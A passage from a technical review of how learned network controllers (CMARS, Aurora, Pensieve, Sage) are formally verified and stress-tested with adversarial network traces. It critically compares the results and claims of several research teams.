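The most drastic counterexample came from CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity in a mobile network among groups of users. Its 19 inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1, and it decides how many units of capacity one group receives. Zangooei and colleagues tested versions with 15 and 30 possible allocations. In a 30-allocation version with two hidden layers, a change of at most 0.001 in the inputs moved the decision from 3 units to 29. In that state, the mobile network was lightly loaded, with few devices, little traffic and no recent failures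 to meet its service targets. Three years earlier, Zangooei and colleagues had found a jump of 16 units in a smaller network after a change of 0.0001.

Gurobi answered all 210 robustness queries for the version with the 26-unit jump. Zangooei and colleagues report 208 proofs and 2 violations. The two violations are probably the same jump in opposite directions, since swapping *x* and *x* + *s* turns one into the other. This version had one of the highest shares of proofs among those they tested. A measurement error of a tenth of a percent can still multiply an allocation nearly tenfold, but an operator who looked only at the share of proofs would conclude that the controller is almost perfectly robust.

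With 15 possible allocations, the network with three hidden layers had many more violations than the one with two, and more of its queries timed out.

### Aurora and the reversal of a decision

For Aurora, Zangooei and colleagues used a retrained ReLU network with nine inputs, which cover the last three intervals instead of the last ten. The network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The controller draws a number *a* from this distribution and uses it to raise or lower its sending rate. Because Aurora doesn't choose from a list of actions, the solver has no pairs of actions to enumerate and compares the two means directly.

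A violation is a change of direction in which the first copy's mean is at least 0.25, so that it tends to speed up, and the second copy's is at most −0.25, so that it tends to slow down. One property raises the share of packets that the receiver acknowledges, and another lowers latency towards its minimum. Neither improvement should make Aurora slow down. The robustness property shifts all nine inputs either way and forbids reversals in both directions. Zangooei and colleagues also write the condition as a difference of more than 0.5 between the means. This is not equivalent, because means of 1.0 and 0.4 meet that condition although both raise the rate.

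Because the controller draws *a* at random, reversing the means doesn't always reverse the action. In the mildest violation, with means of exactly 0.25 and −0.25, the first draw is positive with probability Φ(0.25/0.5) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The second draw is negative with the same probability. If the draws are independent, both happen with probability 0.69² ≈ 0.48. Zangooei and colleagues put the figure at about 40%, which is too low by their own formula.

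Even without a violation, two draws from the same distribution go from positive to negative at most 25% of the time, so even the mildest violation nearly doubles the chance of a reversal. If the operator switches off the random draw, a violation makes the reversal certain.

Each reversal changes the sending rate only slightly. With the step size that Jay and colleagues chose for Aurora, a mean of 0.25 raises the rate by about 0.6% per interval, and a mean of −0.25 lowers it by about as much. The harm depends on how long the controller stays in such states. If two senders started at the same rate, after 100 intervals the one with a mean of 0.25 would be about 3.5 times as fast as the one with a mean of −0.25. The solver checks only single decisions, so its answer doesn't show whether a controller ever stays in such states that long.

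With 70% coverage, all three solvers proved that Aurora satisfied all three properties. With full coverage, Aurora violated all three properties, but only Gurobi detected the violations. Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN timed out on every property.

### What 70% coverage leaves out

A figure of 70% sounds like most of the possible conditions, but it applies to each input separately. For nine inputs, the region that the solvers checked is

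0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

or about 4% of the full volume. For a controller with 25 inputs, even 80% coverage of each leaves only 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. Every counterexample that Gurobi found for Aurora must have at least one measurement in the outer 15% at one end of its range, since the proofs exclude all the others.

Volume is not probability. A connection doesn't wander evenly through all combinations of measurements, and 4% of the volume could in principle contain nearly everything that happens in practice. For Aurora, the reverse is more likely. Its latency ratio can't fall below 1, and it is close to 1 whenever the queue is empty. The ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged is also never below 1, according to *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and equals 1 when nothing is lost. (Zangooei and colleagues describe this input the other way up, as acknowledged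 packets divided by sent packets, which puts the loss-free value at the top of the range instead of the bottom.)

The best network conditions are therefore at the ends of the ranges, and 70% coverage cuts off both ends. If the latency ratio could run from 1 to 5, for example, the checked part would start at 1.6, where latency is 60% above its minimum. As long as the ranges start at their natural limits, the proofs exclude every state in which the link is clear. Orca cut its window for no reason in those states, and a sender on an uncongested link would spend most of its time in them. An engineer who cares about clear links would do better to trim only the bad end of each range.

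### Whether the violations are real faults

Some of the counterexamples may be states that no network can produce. diffRL gives each input its own range, so the solver can combine values that never occur together. For example, raising one of Pensieve's past throughputs without changing the download time implies a larger segment. Aurora's latency ratios and latency gradients come from the same packets, but the solver can combine a steady latency with a steep gradient. Zangooei and colleagues don't report replaying the counterexamples for Pensieve or Aurora in a simulator, so it is unknown how many are spurious.

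They reply that impossible histories can't undermine a proof, because a property that holds for all combinations in a range also holds for the ones that occur. This is correct, but it helps only where there is a proof. If the solver returns a counterexample that is implausible, or that even shows desirable behaviour, they say the engineer can narrow the ranges and run the query again. But the engineer then has to judge every counterexample, and the next run may return another implausible one. Narrower ranges also can't express the link between Pensieve's throughputs and download times.

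A more basic objection is that monotonicity may be the wrong requirement for a controller that responds to trends. Suppose Aurora's last three latency ratios are all 1.02. If the oldest were 1.01 instead, that measurement would be better, but latency would now be rising across the history, and a careful controller might slow down for that reason. The latency property covers this case because it lets each of the three values fall separately, and it would count a large enough slowdown as a violation.

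Zangooei and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a controller sees the last *k* bandwidth measurements, from *x*₁ (the latest) to *x*ₖ (the oldest). The engineer may want to exempt histories in which bandwidth had been rising steadily until the latest measurement. To do so, the engineer restricts the query to states where

*x*ₖ ≥ *x*ₖ₋₁ or *x*ₖ₋₁ ≥ *x*ₖ₋₂ or … or *x*₃ ≥ *x*₂

so that at least one of the earlier steps was not a rise. Each part is linear, and the solvers can handle it. But the engineer has to think of the exception first, and a real controller may respond sensibly to many other patterns.

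This objection matters less for larger violations. A violation for Aurora is a switch from speeding up by 0.6% to slowing down by 0.6%, and a trend could plausibly justify some of these switches. It is much harder to think of a trend that would justify Pensieve's fall from 4300 to 1200 kbps after a tiny rise in throughput. The wide tolerance for Pensieve, which makes the proofs weak, also makes its violations more convincing.

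Zangooei and colleagues suggest that software could one day propose the properties. It would use recorded traces to measure how the controller's output responds to each input, and suggest a monotonicity check wherever the response always goes in the same direction. This would save expert time and could reveal states in which a controller departs from its usual behaviour. It couldn't show that the usual behaviour is right, because the expected direction would come from the controller. For example, a controller that always sped up when losses rose would get a property requiring it to do so.

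A controller can also satisfy these properties without being useful. A video controller that always requests 300 kbps passes every test, because π(*x*) and π(*x* + *s*) are always equal. An Aurora whose output is always 1 would also pass, although it would raise its rate by 2.5% in every interval, however many packets were lost. Zangooei and colleagues accept this point and regard the properties as safety checks for controllers that already earn a high reward. They think violations in such controllers often indicate flaws in training, such as overfitting.

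Combining the two tests excludes the constant controllers, which would earn little reward, but not a controller that performs well on the training links and stops responding to its inputs on others. Such a controller could earn a high average reward and never violate monotonicity or robustness, yet hold its rate steady on a clear link that it never saw in training.

Zangooei and colleagues argue that a proof over a range accounts for every path a connection might take through it, because the proof covers each state along the way. This is true for each decision by itself, but a sender could still stay far too slow through a long series of permitted decisions.

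## Checking sequences of decisions

To rule out a series of permitted decisions that leaves a sender slow on a clear link, a solver has to examine several decisions in a row, along with the measurements the network returns between them. Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL to do this, with Marabou as its solver. whiRL applies model checking, an established way of checking whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state.

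### One query for a whole run

An engineer gives whiRL the trained network and four definitions. The state space is the set of inputs the network might receive, with a range for each. The initial states are those where a run can begin. The transition relation defines which states can directly follow a given state. The bad states are those where the controller's output breaks the requirement.

An Aurora state consists of 30 numbers, three for each of the last ten intervals. Eliyahu and colleagues treat every state as a possible initial state, because a congestion controller has to work from any starting point, for instance after a change of route. A Pensieve run starts after the player has downloaded the first segment at the second-lowest bitrate, when the rest of the history is still zero.

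The transition relation is the hardest of the four to define, since the network can respond to a decision in many ways. But part of it is certain. Aurora's software drops the oldest measurement and adds a new one, so two successive states share nine of their ten measurements:

first state: *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*₁₀

next state: *m*₂, *m*₃, …, *m*₁₁

To check a run of *t* decisions, whiRL chains *t* copies of the network together and searches for states *x*₁ to *x*ₜ such that

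*x*₁ is initial, each state can follow the one before it, and at least one state is bad

Any solution is a complete run that contains a violation. The method is called bounded model checking because it covers only runs up to the chosen length.

Each copy of the network adds another *n* ReLU units, so the worst case grows from 2ⁿ combinations of phases for one copy to 2^(*tn*) for *t* copies. Two copies of Aurora already allow about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, and eight copies have as many units as one copy of Pensieve. The shared history makes the search easier because it reduces the number of separate inputs for eight copies of Aurora from 240 to 51.

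### Safety, liveness and bounded liveness

A safety requirement forbids certain states, so one bad decision is enough to prove a violation. For example, a sender must cut its rate if the link has dropped at least half of its packets in each recent interval, and a video player must never request the highest bitrate when its buffer is nearly empty and downloads are slow.

Under a liveness requirement, something desirable must eventually happen. For example, a sender on a link that stays clear should eventually speed up, and a player on a fast link should eventually leave the lowest bitrate. No finite run can violate such a requirement, because the controller might still do the right thing later. whiRL therefore searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, since the controller could repeat that loop forever. This search can't find violations in which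 an endless run never repeats a state.

The search for loops doesn't work for Pensieve because its states never repeat. One of its inputs is the number of segments left, which falls by one after each download. Eliyahu and colleagues instead use bounded liveness, which requires the desired event to happen by a deadline. For example, a player on a fast link might have to leave the lowest bitrate within eight segments, and a sender might have to speed up within ten intervals once the link is clear.

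They checked four requirements for Aurora and two for Pensieve. A link is clear if all ten intervals have a latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01, a latency gradient between −0.01 and 0.01, and a sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets that arrive) of exactly 1. Heavy loss means a sending ratio of at least 2 with the same low latency, as on a link with a very small buffer.

| Controller | Network conditions | Requirement | Result | Steps | Running time |
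|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Clear link | Eventually change the rate | No violation found | Up to 10 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Clear link | Eventually increase the rate | Violated | 2 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss | Cut the rate at once | Violated | 1 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss | Eventually cut the rate | No violation found | Up to 8 | Seconds for 3 steps, hours for 7 or 8, no answer within 24 hours for 9 |
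| Pensieve | Downloads under 4 s, at least 4 s in the buffer | Eventually leave the lowest bitrate | Violated | Every length from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
| Pensieve | Downloads over 4 s, 4 s in the buffer | Eventually choose the lowest bitrate | No violation found | 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |

"No violation found" does not prove that the requirement always holds, because a longer run might contain a violation. The requirement in the first row is also very weak, since any output other than exactly 0 satisfies it. A steady output of 0.001 would satisfy it, for example, but Aurora would then need almost 28,000 intervals to double its rate.

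### The counterexamples

On the clear link, Aurora keeps cutting its rate until it reaches the lowest rate it can choose, and stays there. Orca's failure at second 17 was similar, but here the controller never recovers. The check for standstills that Kazak and colleagues ran on Custard would have missed this counterexample. The run is physically plausible, because a sender that slows down on a clear link leaves the queue empty, so a real link could keep returning the same good measurements.

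Aurora makes a single wrong decision when it keeps its rate unchanged under high, fluctuating loss. The search for loops under the same conditions found none in which Aurora never cuts its rate.

In the longest Pensieve counterexample, a 36-second video, Pensieve chooses 300 kbps for every segment after the first. These eight segments earn 1.95 points under the reward formula from the first section. If the link was fast enough for the highest bitrate, switching to it right after the first segment would have earned 30.85 points.

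The condition "downloads under 4 seconds" also includes slow links. A 300 kbps segment contains 1.2 megabits, so a 3.9-second download means the link delivers about 0.31 Mbps. At that speed, a 750 kbps segment would take almost 10 seconds, so the lowest bitrate is the right choice. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the inputs in their counterexamples showed that higher bitrates were possible, so these runs may be real failures. An engineer who reuses the requirement should still define a fast link more strictly.

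They suspect that Pensieve failed on the fast link and passed on the slow one because its reward penalises stalls heavily. The course of training fits this explanation. Aurora met two of its four requirements after the first of seven training episodes and never met the other two. The requirements that Pensieve met also held from early in training. Longer training of the same kind would probably not have removed the violations.

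### Proofs for runs of any length

In the same year, Amir, Schapira and Katz extended the tool in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their version, whiRL 2.0, can prove requirements for runs of any length by using *k*-induction, where *k* is a number of consecutive steps. The base case is a bounded check that no run violates the requirement in its first *k* steps. In the inductive step, the solver searches for *k* + 1 consecutive states, anywhere in a run, where the first *k* satisfy the requirement and the last violates it. If neither query finds a violation, the requirement always holds, because the first violation in any run would have to occur within the first *k* steps or immediately after *k* states that satisfy the requirement.

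A simplified version of Aurora shows how this works for liveness. Suppose the controller sees only the latency of the last two intervals, *p* and then *q*, as percentages above the minimum. On a clear link, both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose its output is

*a* = 0.6 − (*q* − *p*)

so that it speeds up unless latency has just risen by 0.6 points or more. The requirement is that it eventually speeds up if the link stays clear.

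A query about one decision has a solution. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, the output is −0.4, and the controller slows down. This doesn't settle the matter, because the next decision could be an increase. For the second decision, a new measurement *r* arrives, and the controller sees *q* and *r*. Two decisions in a row without an increase would require

*q* − *p* ≥ 0.6 and *r* − *q* ≥ 0.6

Adding the two gives *r* − *p* ≥ 1.2, which is impossible when both values lie between 0 and 1.

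The base case applies this argument to the first two decisions of a run, and the inductive step applies it to any later pair. Because Aurora can start in any state, every later pair is also the first pair of some other run, so a single query covers both cases. The inductive step doesn't require the assumption that earlier pairs contained an increase. The controller therefore speeds up at least once in every two decisions as long as the link stays clear.

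The proof depends on the sliding window, which makes the two decisions share *q*. Otherwise, the solver could assign both decisions a rise from 0 to 1, and the query would have a solution.

whiRL 2.0 alternates between bounded checks, which can find a violation, and induction queries, which can prove that there is none. It adds one step after each unsuccessful round and stops when one of the two succeeds or time runs out.

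### The new proofs

For Aurora under heavy loss, the first version of whiRL found no violation in eight steps and then timed out. Amir and colleagues later proved with *k* = 5, in about 4.5 hours, that Aurora cuts its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions. The other four decisions may be increases. Four outputs of 1 raise the rate by about 10%, and a single output of −0.1 lowers it by only 0.25%, so the sender could satisfy this requirement and still speed up without limit while losing half of its packets. A requirement on the sum of the five outputs would be more useful and would still be linear.

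For the clear link, Amir and colleagues report a proof with *k* = 2, which took a few seconds, that Aurora eventually increases its rate. But Eliyahu and colleagues had found a violation of that requirement, and the two results can't both be true of the same network in the same model. The violation is a loop that can repeat forever without an increase, so it contains two consecutive decisions of the kind that the induction query searched for and didn't find.

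The proof may concern a different requirement. Amir and colleagues present their two Aurora proofs as settling the liveness requirements that the first whiRL could not. On the clear link, that was the requirement to eventually *change* the rate. The slides for *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* also list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" separately. However, the paper's appendix defines the proven requirement as an increase, so the two teams may have used differently trained networks. An increase is also a change, so the proof covers the weaker requirement either way.

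Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, rechecked all four Aurora requirements with their own tool, Reinfier. They agree with Eliyahu and colleagues on three, including the violated requirement to eventually increase the rate, but they report a violation of the requirement to eventually cut the rate under heavy loss. By the formula they give, any run of distinct states without a cut counts as a violation, and Reinfier begins with runs of a single state. A single missed cut is therefore enough, and whiRL had already found one. This would explain the disagreement without refuting the proof by Amir and colleagues. For the same reason, Reinfier's result on the clear link is weak evidence that Aurora can go forever without speeding up.

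According to their appendix, Amir and colleagues proved only that Pensieve never prefers the highest bitrate when downloads are slow, so it could still request 2850 kbps. This is much narrower than their description of the result, which is that Pensieve lowers its bitrate on a slow link. The proof also assumes that the buffer holds exactly 4 seconds, that the last segment came at the second-lowest bitrate, and that all eight download times are equal, with values from 4 to 15 seconds checked in steps of 0.1. The queries took about 20 minutes and used *k* = 1, so each covers a single decision.

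### Invariants and abstraction

An invariant is a condition that holds in every initial state and that no transition can break. If no bad state satisfies it, the controller can never reach a bad state, and the solver doesn't have to follow long runs. Finding a useful invariant is very difficult in general, so with whiRL 2.0 the engineer chooses the invariant's form and the tool searches for the right numbers.

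For Aurora on a clear link, the tool searches for the largest cut that the network can make in one decision. If the search range is 0 to −1, the tool first checks whether the network can output −0.5 or lower. It then checks −0.75 if so, or −0.25 if not. Seven such queries locate the lowest possible output to within 0.01. The result shows how serious a violation can be. For example, an output of −0.1 lowers the rate by only 0.25%, though 1,000 of them in a row would lower it by more than 90%.

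This limit describes single decisions, and an engineer has to combine it with other arguments to draw conclusions about a run. It is not an invariant that could prove Aurora safe, because every Aurora state is an initial state, so a condition that holds in all initial states also holds in the bad ones.

A similar search found the loss rates at which Aurora fails to slow down. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, but the copies had learned different rules. Some failed only if the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. Others failed once the sending ratios exceeded a fixed value, regardless of how much they varied.

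Abstraction lets inputs that seem irrelevant take any value. If the requirement still holds, it holds whatever those inputs are. Amir and colleagues used this on DeepRM, a learned scheduler that assigns computing jobs to a cluster. The first version of whiRL had found cases in which DeepRM started a job although no resources were free. Amir and colleagues let resource use take any value, and the solver proved that whenever all jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting. The earlier counterexamples were therefore instances of a general rule.

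### What the model lets the network do

In the queries about a clear link, the modelled network may return any latency within the permitted range after each decision, and the sending ratio is always 1. The model contains no bandwidth, queue or competing sender. Aurora's output has no effect on its next measurement, so the link stays clear however much Aurora raises its rate.

Proofs remain valid in such a model, because every real run in which the link stays clear is also a run of the model. A counterexample, however, may be a run that could not really occur. Eliyahu and colleagues choose this kind of model when they can't describe the network exactly.

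Pensieve's model ties the inputs together more closely, because the controller's choice determines the last bitrate and the segment size in the next state. But the transition relation, as Eliyahu and colleagues describe it, doesn't connect the buffer level to the download time. If a player with 4 seconds in its buffer downloads a 4-second segment in 1 second, the buffer rises to 7 seconds. The model also lets it stay at 4, which could make a cautious choice look like a failure. For the slow link, a constant 4 seconds is realistic, because a 5-second download empties the buffer and the new segment refills it to 4. Eliyahu and colleagues don't report replaying their counterexamples in a simulator.

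A model that leaves out something a real network can do is more dangerous, because it can make a proof invalid. Modeling the history as a sliding window doesn't carry this risk, because the controller's own software shifts the history by one place whatever the network does.

A proof is also less useful when the requirement's conditions rarely hold. On a path with a minimum round-trip time of 50 milliseconds, a latency ratio of at most 1.01 allows only half a millisecond of extra delay. The 5% measurement noise that disrupted Orca would push many intervals outside this range. The condition on loss is even stricter, because a single lost packet raises the sending ratio above 1. If a link drops 1% of packets at random and the sender transmits 125 packets per interval, the probability of ten intervals without a loss is 0.99¹²⁵⁰, or less than four in a million. Jay and colleagues found that Aurora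 did much better than Cubic on links like this, but a proof about clear links would almost never apply to them. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these limits rather arbitrarily.

### Whether a system like Sage can be modelled

Hè and colleagues (2026) argue that formal verification is impractical for Sage. To verify its throughput, an operator would have to model the neural network, the way Linux spaces out packets, the acknowledgements that trigger new ones, the queues and the changing link, all together over hundreds of round trips. They count whiRL among the tools that work only with simplified models.

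The number of decisions alone supports their argument. Sage decides every 10 milliseconds, so it made 185 decisions in the 1.85 seconds it took to exceed 100 packets after an outage. whiRL gave no answer within a day when checking a sequence of nine decisions by Aurora.

Most current methods also check single decisions, according to Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini's *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). They write that a check over several steps needs an environment whose behaviour is known or can be approximated conservatively, and that the approximation becomes looser as the run gets longer. For example, if a solver is given only the constraint that Aurora's output lies between −1 and 1, the sending rate is still within 2.5% of its starting value after one interval, but after 28 intervals it could be anywhere from half to double that value.

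Still, a proof doesn't require a faithful model. Packet spacing and queues affect Sage's decisions only through its 69 inputs, so a model that allows every combination of inputs covers their effects. If the requirement is suitable, *k*-induction can also cover an endless run with a few copies of the neural network. An engineer could try to prove in this way that Sage never cuts its rate five times in a row while its measurements show a clear link.

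Such a proof would be harder for Sage than for Aurora, even apart from Sage's larger number of inputs. Aurora's input contains ten individual measurements, nine of which carry over exactly to the next state. Most of Sage's inputs summarise whole time windows. When an old measurement leaves a window, its value is not in the state, so the solver can't calculate the new average exactly. A permissive model would have to allow a range of values, so more of its counterexamples would be spurious.

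The objection doesn't apply to single decisions, because the solver needs no model of what happens next. *Canopy* (2024), a later version of *C3*, reports proofs about single decisions for a retrained Orca over large parts of its input space. But Hè and colleagues want to know how much throughput Sage loses compared with BBR on the same link. That depends on the link's bandwidth and how both controllers would have used it, and a model that permits any measurement doesn't include this information. The researchers therefore run the controllers in the network environment and search for conditions in which the gap is large.

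## Searching for network conditions that cause failure

Choosing the traces is the hard part of tests that run the real controller. If bandwidth can take one of ten values in each second of a one-minute trace, there are 10⁶⁰ possible traces, so a search program has to use the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next.

Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, used reinforcement learning for this search. They trained a second agent, the adversary, to set network conditions that make the controller under test perform badly although good performance was possible. They demonstrated the method in simulation on video streaming and congestion control, and also used it to train more robust controllers.

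The search is useful only if it requires that good performance was possible. Otherwise, it can select conditions under which every choice scores badly. Suppose a player has 4 seconds of video in its buffer, its last segment had a bitrate of 0.3 Mbps, and the link delivers only 0.05 Mbps. Even the smallest segment takes 24 seconds to arrive, so playback stalls for 20 seconds. Under Pensieve's reward formula, the best possible choice earns 0.3 − 86 = −85.7. In the worked example from the first section, a request for 4.3 Mbps on a 1 Mbps link earned −38.81, and a better choice would have earned 0.75. An adversary that looked only for low scores would select the 0.05 Mbps link, even though the gap to the best choice there is 0 if the player picks the smallest segment. An adversary that looked for the largest gap would select the 1 Mbps example, where the gap is 39.56.

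Researchers call this gap regret. Hè and colleagues write that earlier searches, including the one by Gilad and colleagues, minimise the controller's raw reward. This is a misreading of Gilad and colleagues, who look for conditions in which good performance is feasible. The same group later described its benchmark as a model of optimal performance.

### Changing the network instead of the inputs

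Projected gradient descent can find failures in image classifiers with less computation. It computes how the neural network's output responds to each input, changes all the inputs slightly in the harmful direction, and repeats. It doesn't work well for Sage because Sage's 69 inputs depend on one another. Changing each input independently could produce impossible combinations, such as a minimum round-trip time above the average for the same period.

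Some impossible combinations are harder to recognise. Hè and colleagues give the example of a fully used link with massive queue drops and no congestion. An engineer who saw only the inputs could easily misjudge this case, because a sender that overfills a very small buffer can cause heavy losses at full throughput with hardly any delay. The inputs also depend on Sage's earlier decisions, so a sequence of inputs is possible only if some link would have produced it in response to those decisions.

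Searching over traces of bandwidth, loss and delay avoids both problems. The test program sends packets through a queue and the controller measures them as usual, so every combination of inputs comes from an actual run. The traces may still be unrealistic, and a one-minute trace takes a minute to run when the test uses real networking code.

### Noisy tests of production code

*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) extends the work of Gilad and colleagues from simulations to real implementations. It uses the network emulator Mahimahi, which passes real traffic through an artificial link. Each trace has several intervals, which vary in bandwidth (1 to 100 Mbps), latency (5 to 100 milliseconds) and duration (0.5 to 2.5 seconds). The buffer size stays constant within a trace. Packets are lost only when the buffer overflows, so AdvNet doesn't test random loss.

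The user chooses a target and a reference, which can be another controller or a calculated limit such as the available bandwidth. If higher values are better, the score of a trace is

(reference − target) / the larger of the two

A target that reaches 20 Mbps where the reference reaches 80 thus gives a score of 0.75.

AdvNet searches with a genetic algorithm. It swaps stretches between traces in a collection and replaces some values at random, and higher-scoring traces gradually replace the others. Ahmed and colleagues decided against a reinforcement learning adversary because it would have to react to the target and the reference while both were running. When they tried this, small timing differences made the two runs diverge, and the adversary learned from outdated information. The genetic algorithm generates each trace in full before the run starts.

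Emulation also gives a slightly different score each time the same trace is run. This affects any search that picks the highest score, because a high score is partly luck. Suppose 100 traces all have a true score of 50%, and random variation typically shifts a measurement by 10 points. The highest of the 100 measurements will be about 75%, but rerunning that trace will give 50% on average.

AdvNet therefore takes the median of several runs during the search and spends the last tenth of its time retesting the best traces. It reruns the top 25, drops the half with the lowest averages, and repeats this until at most five remain. It retests those for the rest of the time. Ahmed and colleagues then measure the chosen trace once more, so that luck in the search doesn't inflate the score they report. In one-hour trials, the genetic algorithm found scores 23% higher on average than random search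 did.

They tested 17 congestion controllers from the Linux kernel against one another, under two performance measures, and found adversarial traces in 448 of 544 cases. One trace revealed a kernel bug. In that trace, latency stayed high for about a second and then fell sharply, so later packets overtook earlier ones. BBR resent a packet that was only late, and the original arrived before the copy. When the copy arrived, the receiver stopped updating its acknowledgements correctly, and BBR sent nothing until a timer expired. The search did not find this bug in a newer kernel.

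In another test, BBR or Cubic ran normally for 40 to 80 seconds and then sent only one packet at a time until the run ended. The BBR developers acknowledged the problem. AdvNet also found traces on which version 1 of BBR achieved more than five times the throughput of version 3.

None of AdvNet's targets was a learned controller. Ahmed and colleagues have built a prototype for video streaming but report no results from it. Their findings matter for tests of learned controllers because they show how much the choice of reference controller affects the result. When throughput and latency were weighted equally, comparisons with only 6 of the 16 other controllers revealed a large weakness in BBR. An engineer who compared BBR with just one of the other ten would have concluded it was fairly robust.

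The scores also depend on the performance measure. When only throughput counted, Vegas scored above 0.9 as a target against every reference. Vegas slows down when delay rises, so some of this gap may be throughput it lost by keeping delay low.

### Regret against the best of several controllers

REGUARD, the system that Hè and colleagues built, reduces the dependence on a single reference by running several and using the best one on each trace. If J(π, *e*) is the expected total reward of controller π on trace *e*, the regret is

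R(*e*) = max J(π′, *e*) − J(π, *e*)

where the maximum covers all controllers π′ in a chosen reference class. The search looks for the trace with the largest R among those that meet the operator's limits. For example, an operator can cap the loss rate at 0.01% or restrict how fast the bandwidth changes.

REGUARD's adversary is a reinforcement learning agent. In each interval, it observes the state the controller has produced and sets the network conditions for the next interval. In the usual set-up for Sage, it sets only the bandwidth, on a logarithmic scale, so if the limits were 1 and 100 Mbps, half of its range would cover 1 to 10 Mbps. Other set-ups also let it change loss and delay.

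Hè and colleagues had to solve the synchronisation problem that Ahmed and colleagues avoided. They run Sage, BBR, Cubic and NewReno at the same time, each in its own copy of Mahimahi with a separate queue and separate connection state, so that one controller's packets can't delay another's. A control program applies every link change to all four copies at the same moment. The copies report which settings they applied, and the program ends the run early if one of them is late or has stopped.

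In each interval, a congestion controller earns

0.60 × rate + 0.25 × delay score − 0.15 × loss

The rate is the share of the link's capacity that the controller uses, and the delay score is the lowest possible round-trip time divided by the current one. A controller that fills the link without causing a queue or losses scores 0.85. One that sends almost nothing scores about 0.25, because its few packets don't have to queue. That is 29% of the maximum, so a gap of more than 71% is possible only if the controller also causes delay or losses.

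Pensieve's reference, which is given the bandwidth in advance, searches only a few segments ahead because it tries every sequence of bitrates. With six bitrates, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences for five segments, but 6⁴⁸ for a 48-segment video, which is too many to try.

### Sage after losses and bandwidth drops

On one 50-second trace, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR. Hè and colleagues describe the trace as a fast link with occasional packet loss. BBR stayed near the link's capacity, but Sage cut its rate sharply after the losses. Such a trace favours BBR, which bases its rate on estimates of bandwidth and delay. Still, an operator could have had much higher throughput on this link by running BBR.

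Bandwidth drops caused a similar failure. When a link fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, Sage reduced its window from 261 packets to 11 and took 9.15 seconds to recover to half its earlier size. Hè and colleagues compare Sage with BBR, which also cut its window but regained half of it within 50 milliseconds and averaged 1,097 packets over the next second.

This comparison favours BBR less clearly than it seems to. A window of 1,097 packets holds about 13 megabits, which a 5 Mbps link takes 2.6 seconds to deliver. If the link stayed slow for that second, BBR was building a long queue, and cutting the window, as Sage did, was the correct response. Sage's slow recovery after the bandwidth returned, described in the first section, is stronger evidence against it.

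Sage's largest gap on the traces that REGUARD found was 70.21%. If this percentage comes from the reward formula above, a sender that transmitted almost nothing would have about the same gap. For example, on a link that BBR filled without a queue, a sender with 94% less throughput and no queue or losses would have a gap of about 66%.

### Comparison with other searches

Hè and colleagues report that Sage and Park performed 43 to 64% worse than achievable, although their summary applies this range to all three controllers, including Pensieve. Park, a learned load balancer that assigns incoming jobs to servers, had an average gap of 43.49%. On the traces found by REGUARD, it sent 76.3% of all jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. For Pensieve, they report the logarithm of the gap because long stalls make the gap very large.

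They compared REGUARD with several other searches. Random search draws the conditions uniformly from their full ranges. Indago trains a second neural network on past episodes to predict when the controller will fail, and then looks for conditions where it predicts failure. *Genet* (2022) presents a training method that looks for conditions under which the current controller still has much to learn. In this comparison, it measures the gap to a single hand-written rule for each task. The results for Pensieve were:

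| Source of the traces | Average logarithm of the gap | Roughly, in reward points |
|---|---|---|
| REGUARD | 4.84 | 69,000 |
| Random search | 4.00 | 10,000 |
| Indago | 1.29 | 19 |
| *Genet* | 1.21 | 16 |
| Gilad and colleagues | 1.19 | 15 |
| Ordinary traces | 1.09 | 12 |

An increase of 1 on this scale means a gap ten times as large. REGUARD's gap (4.84) is therefore about 7 times that of random search (4.00) and more than 5,000 times that on ordinary traces.

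The low scores of the other three methods are surprising, because these methods use feedback from the controller and random search still found gaps hundreds of times larger. They likely searched a narrower range of conditions, since random search covers even the most extreme values. Hè and colleagues don't state whether all the searches had the same limits. If the limits differed, the scores in the table partly reflect the limits as well as the search methods.

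Random search produced an average gap of 40.66% for Sage, compared with 63.84% for REGUARD. For Park, the best of the other methods was the one by Gilad and colleagues, at 7.05%. The ranking also depends on the measure: when the gap is adjusted for the size of the rewards on each trace, Sage's was slightly larger on Genet's traces (0.302) than on REGUARD's (0.288). Genet wasn't designed to find the worst case, so this comparison is little evidence of how well it serves its intended purpose.

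### What the theorem proves

Hè and colleagues prove a theorem about how close the trace they find is to the worst one, in terms of two errors. The search error ε is the largest regret the program could have measured on any permitted trace minus the regret on the trace it returned. The reference error δ is how far the reference falls short of the best controller in the class on the true worst trace.

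Let M be the measured regret on the returned trace and W the true worst-case regret. A weak reference can only make the measured regret too small, so W is at least M. In the other direction, the measured regret on the worst trace is at least W − δ, and the search missed the largest measurable value by ε. Together, these facts give

M ≤ W ≤ M + ε + δ

The left side proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the trace found. This is useful, but any trace gives such a lower bound, even one drawn at random. The right side would give the operator an upper bound if ε and δ were known, but the method doesn't measure them. An operator who had run only the random search on Sage could not have known that another search would find an average gap more than one and a half times as large.

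Hè and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is conditional and that a reinforcement learning search may not come within any particular ε of the optimum. They call the result a "near-tight certificate", which is stronger than their experiments justify, because the experiments don't show that either error is small.

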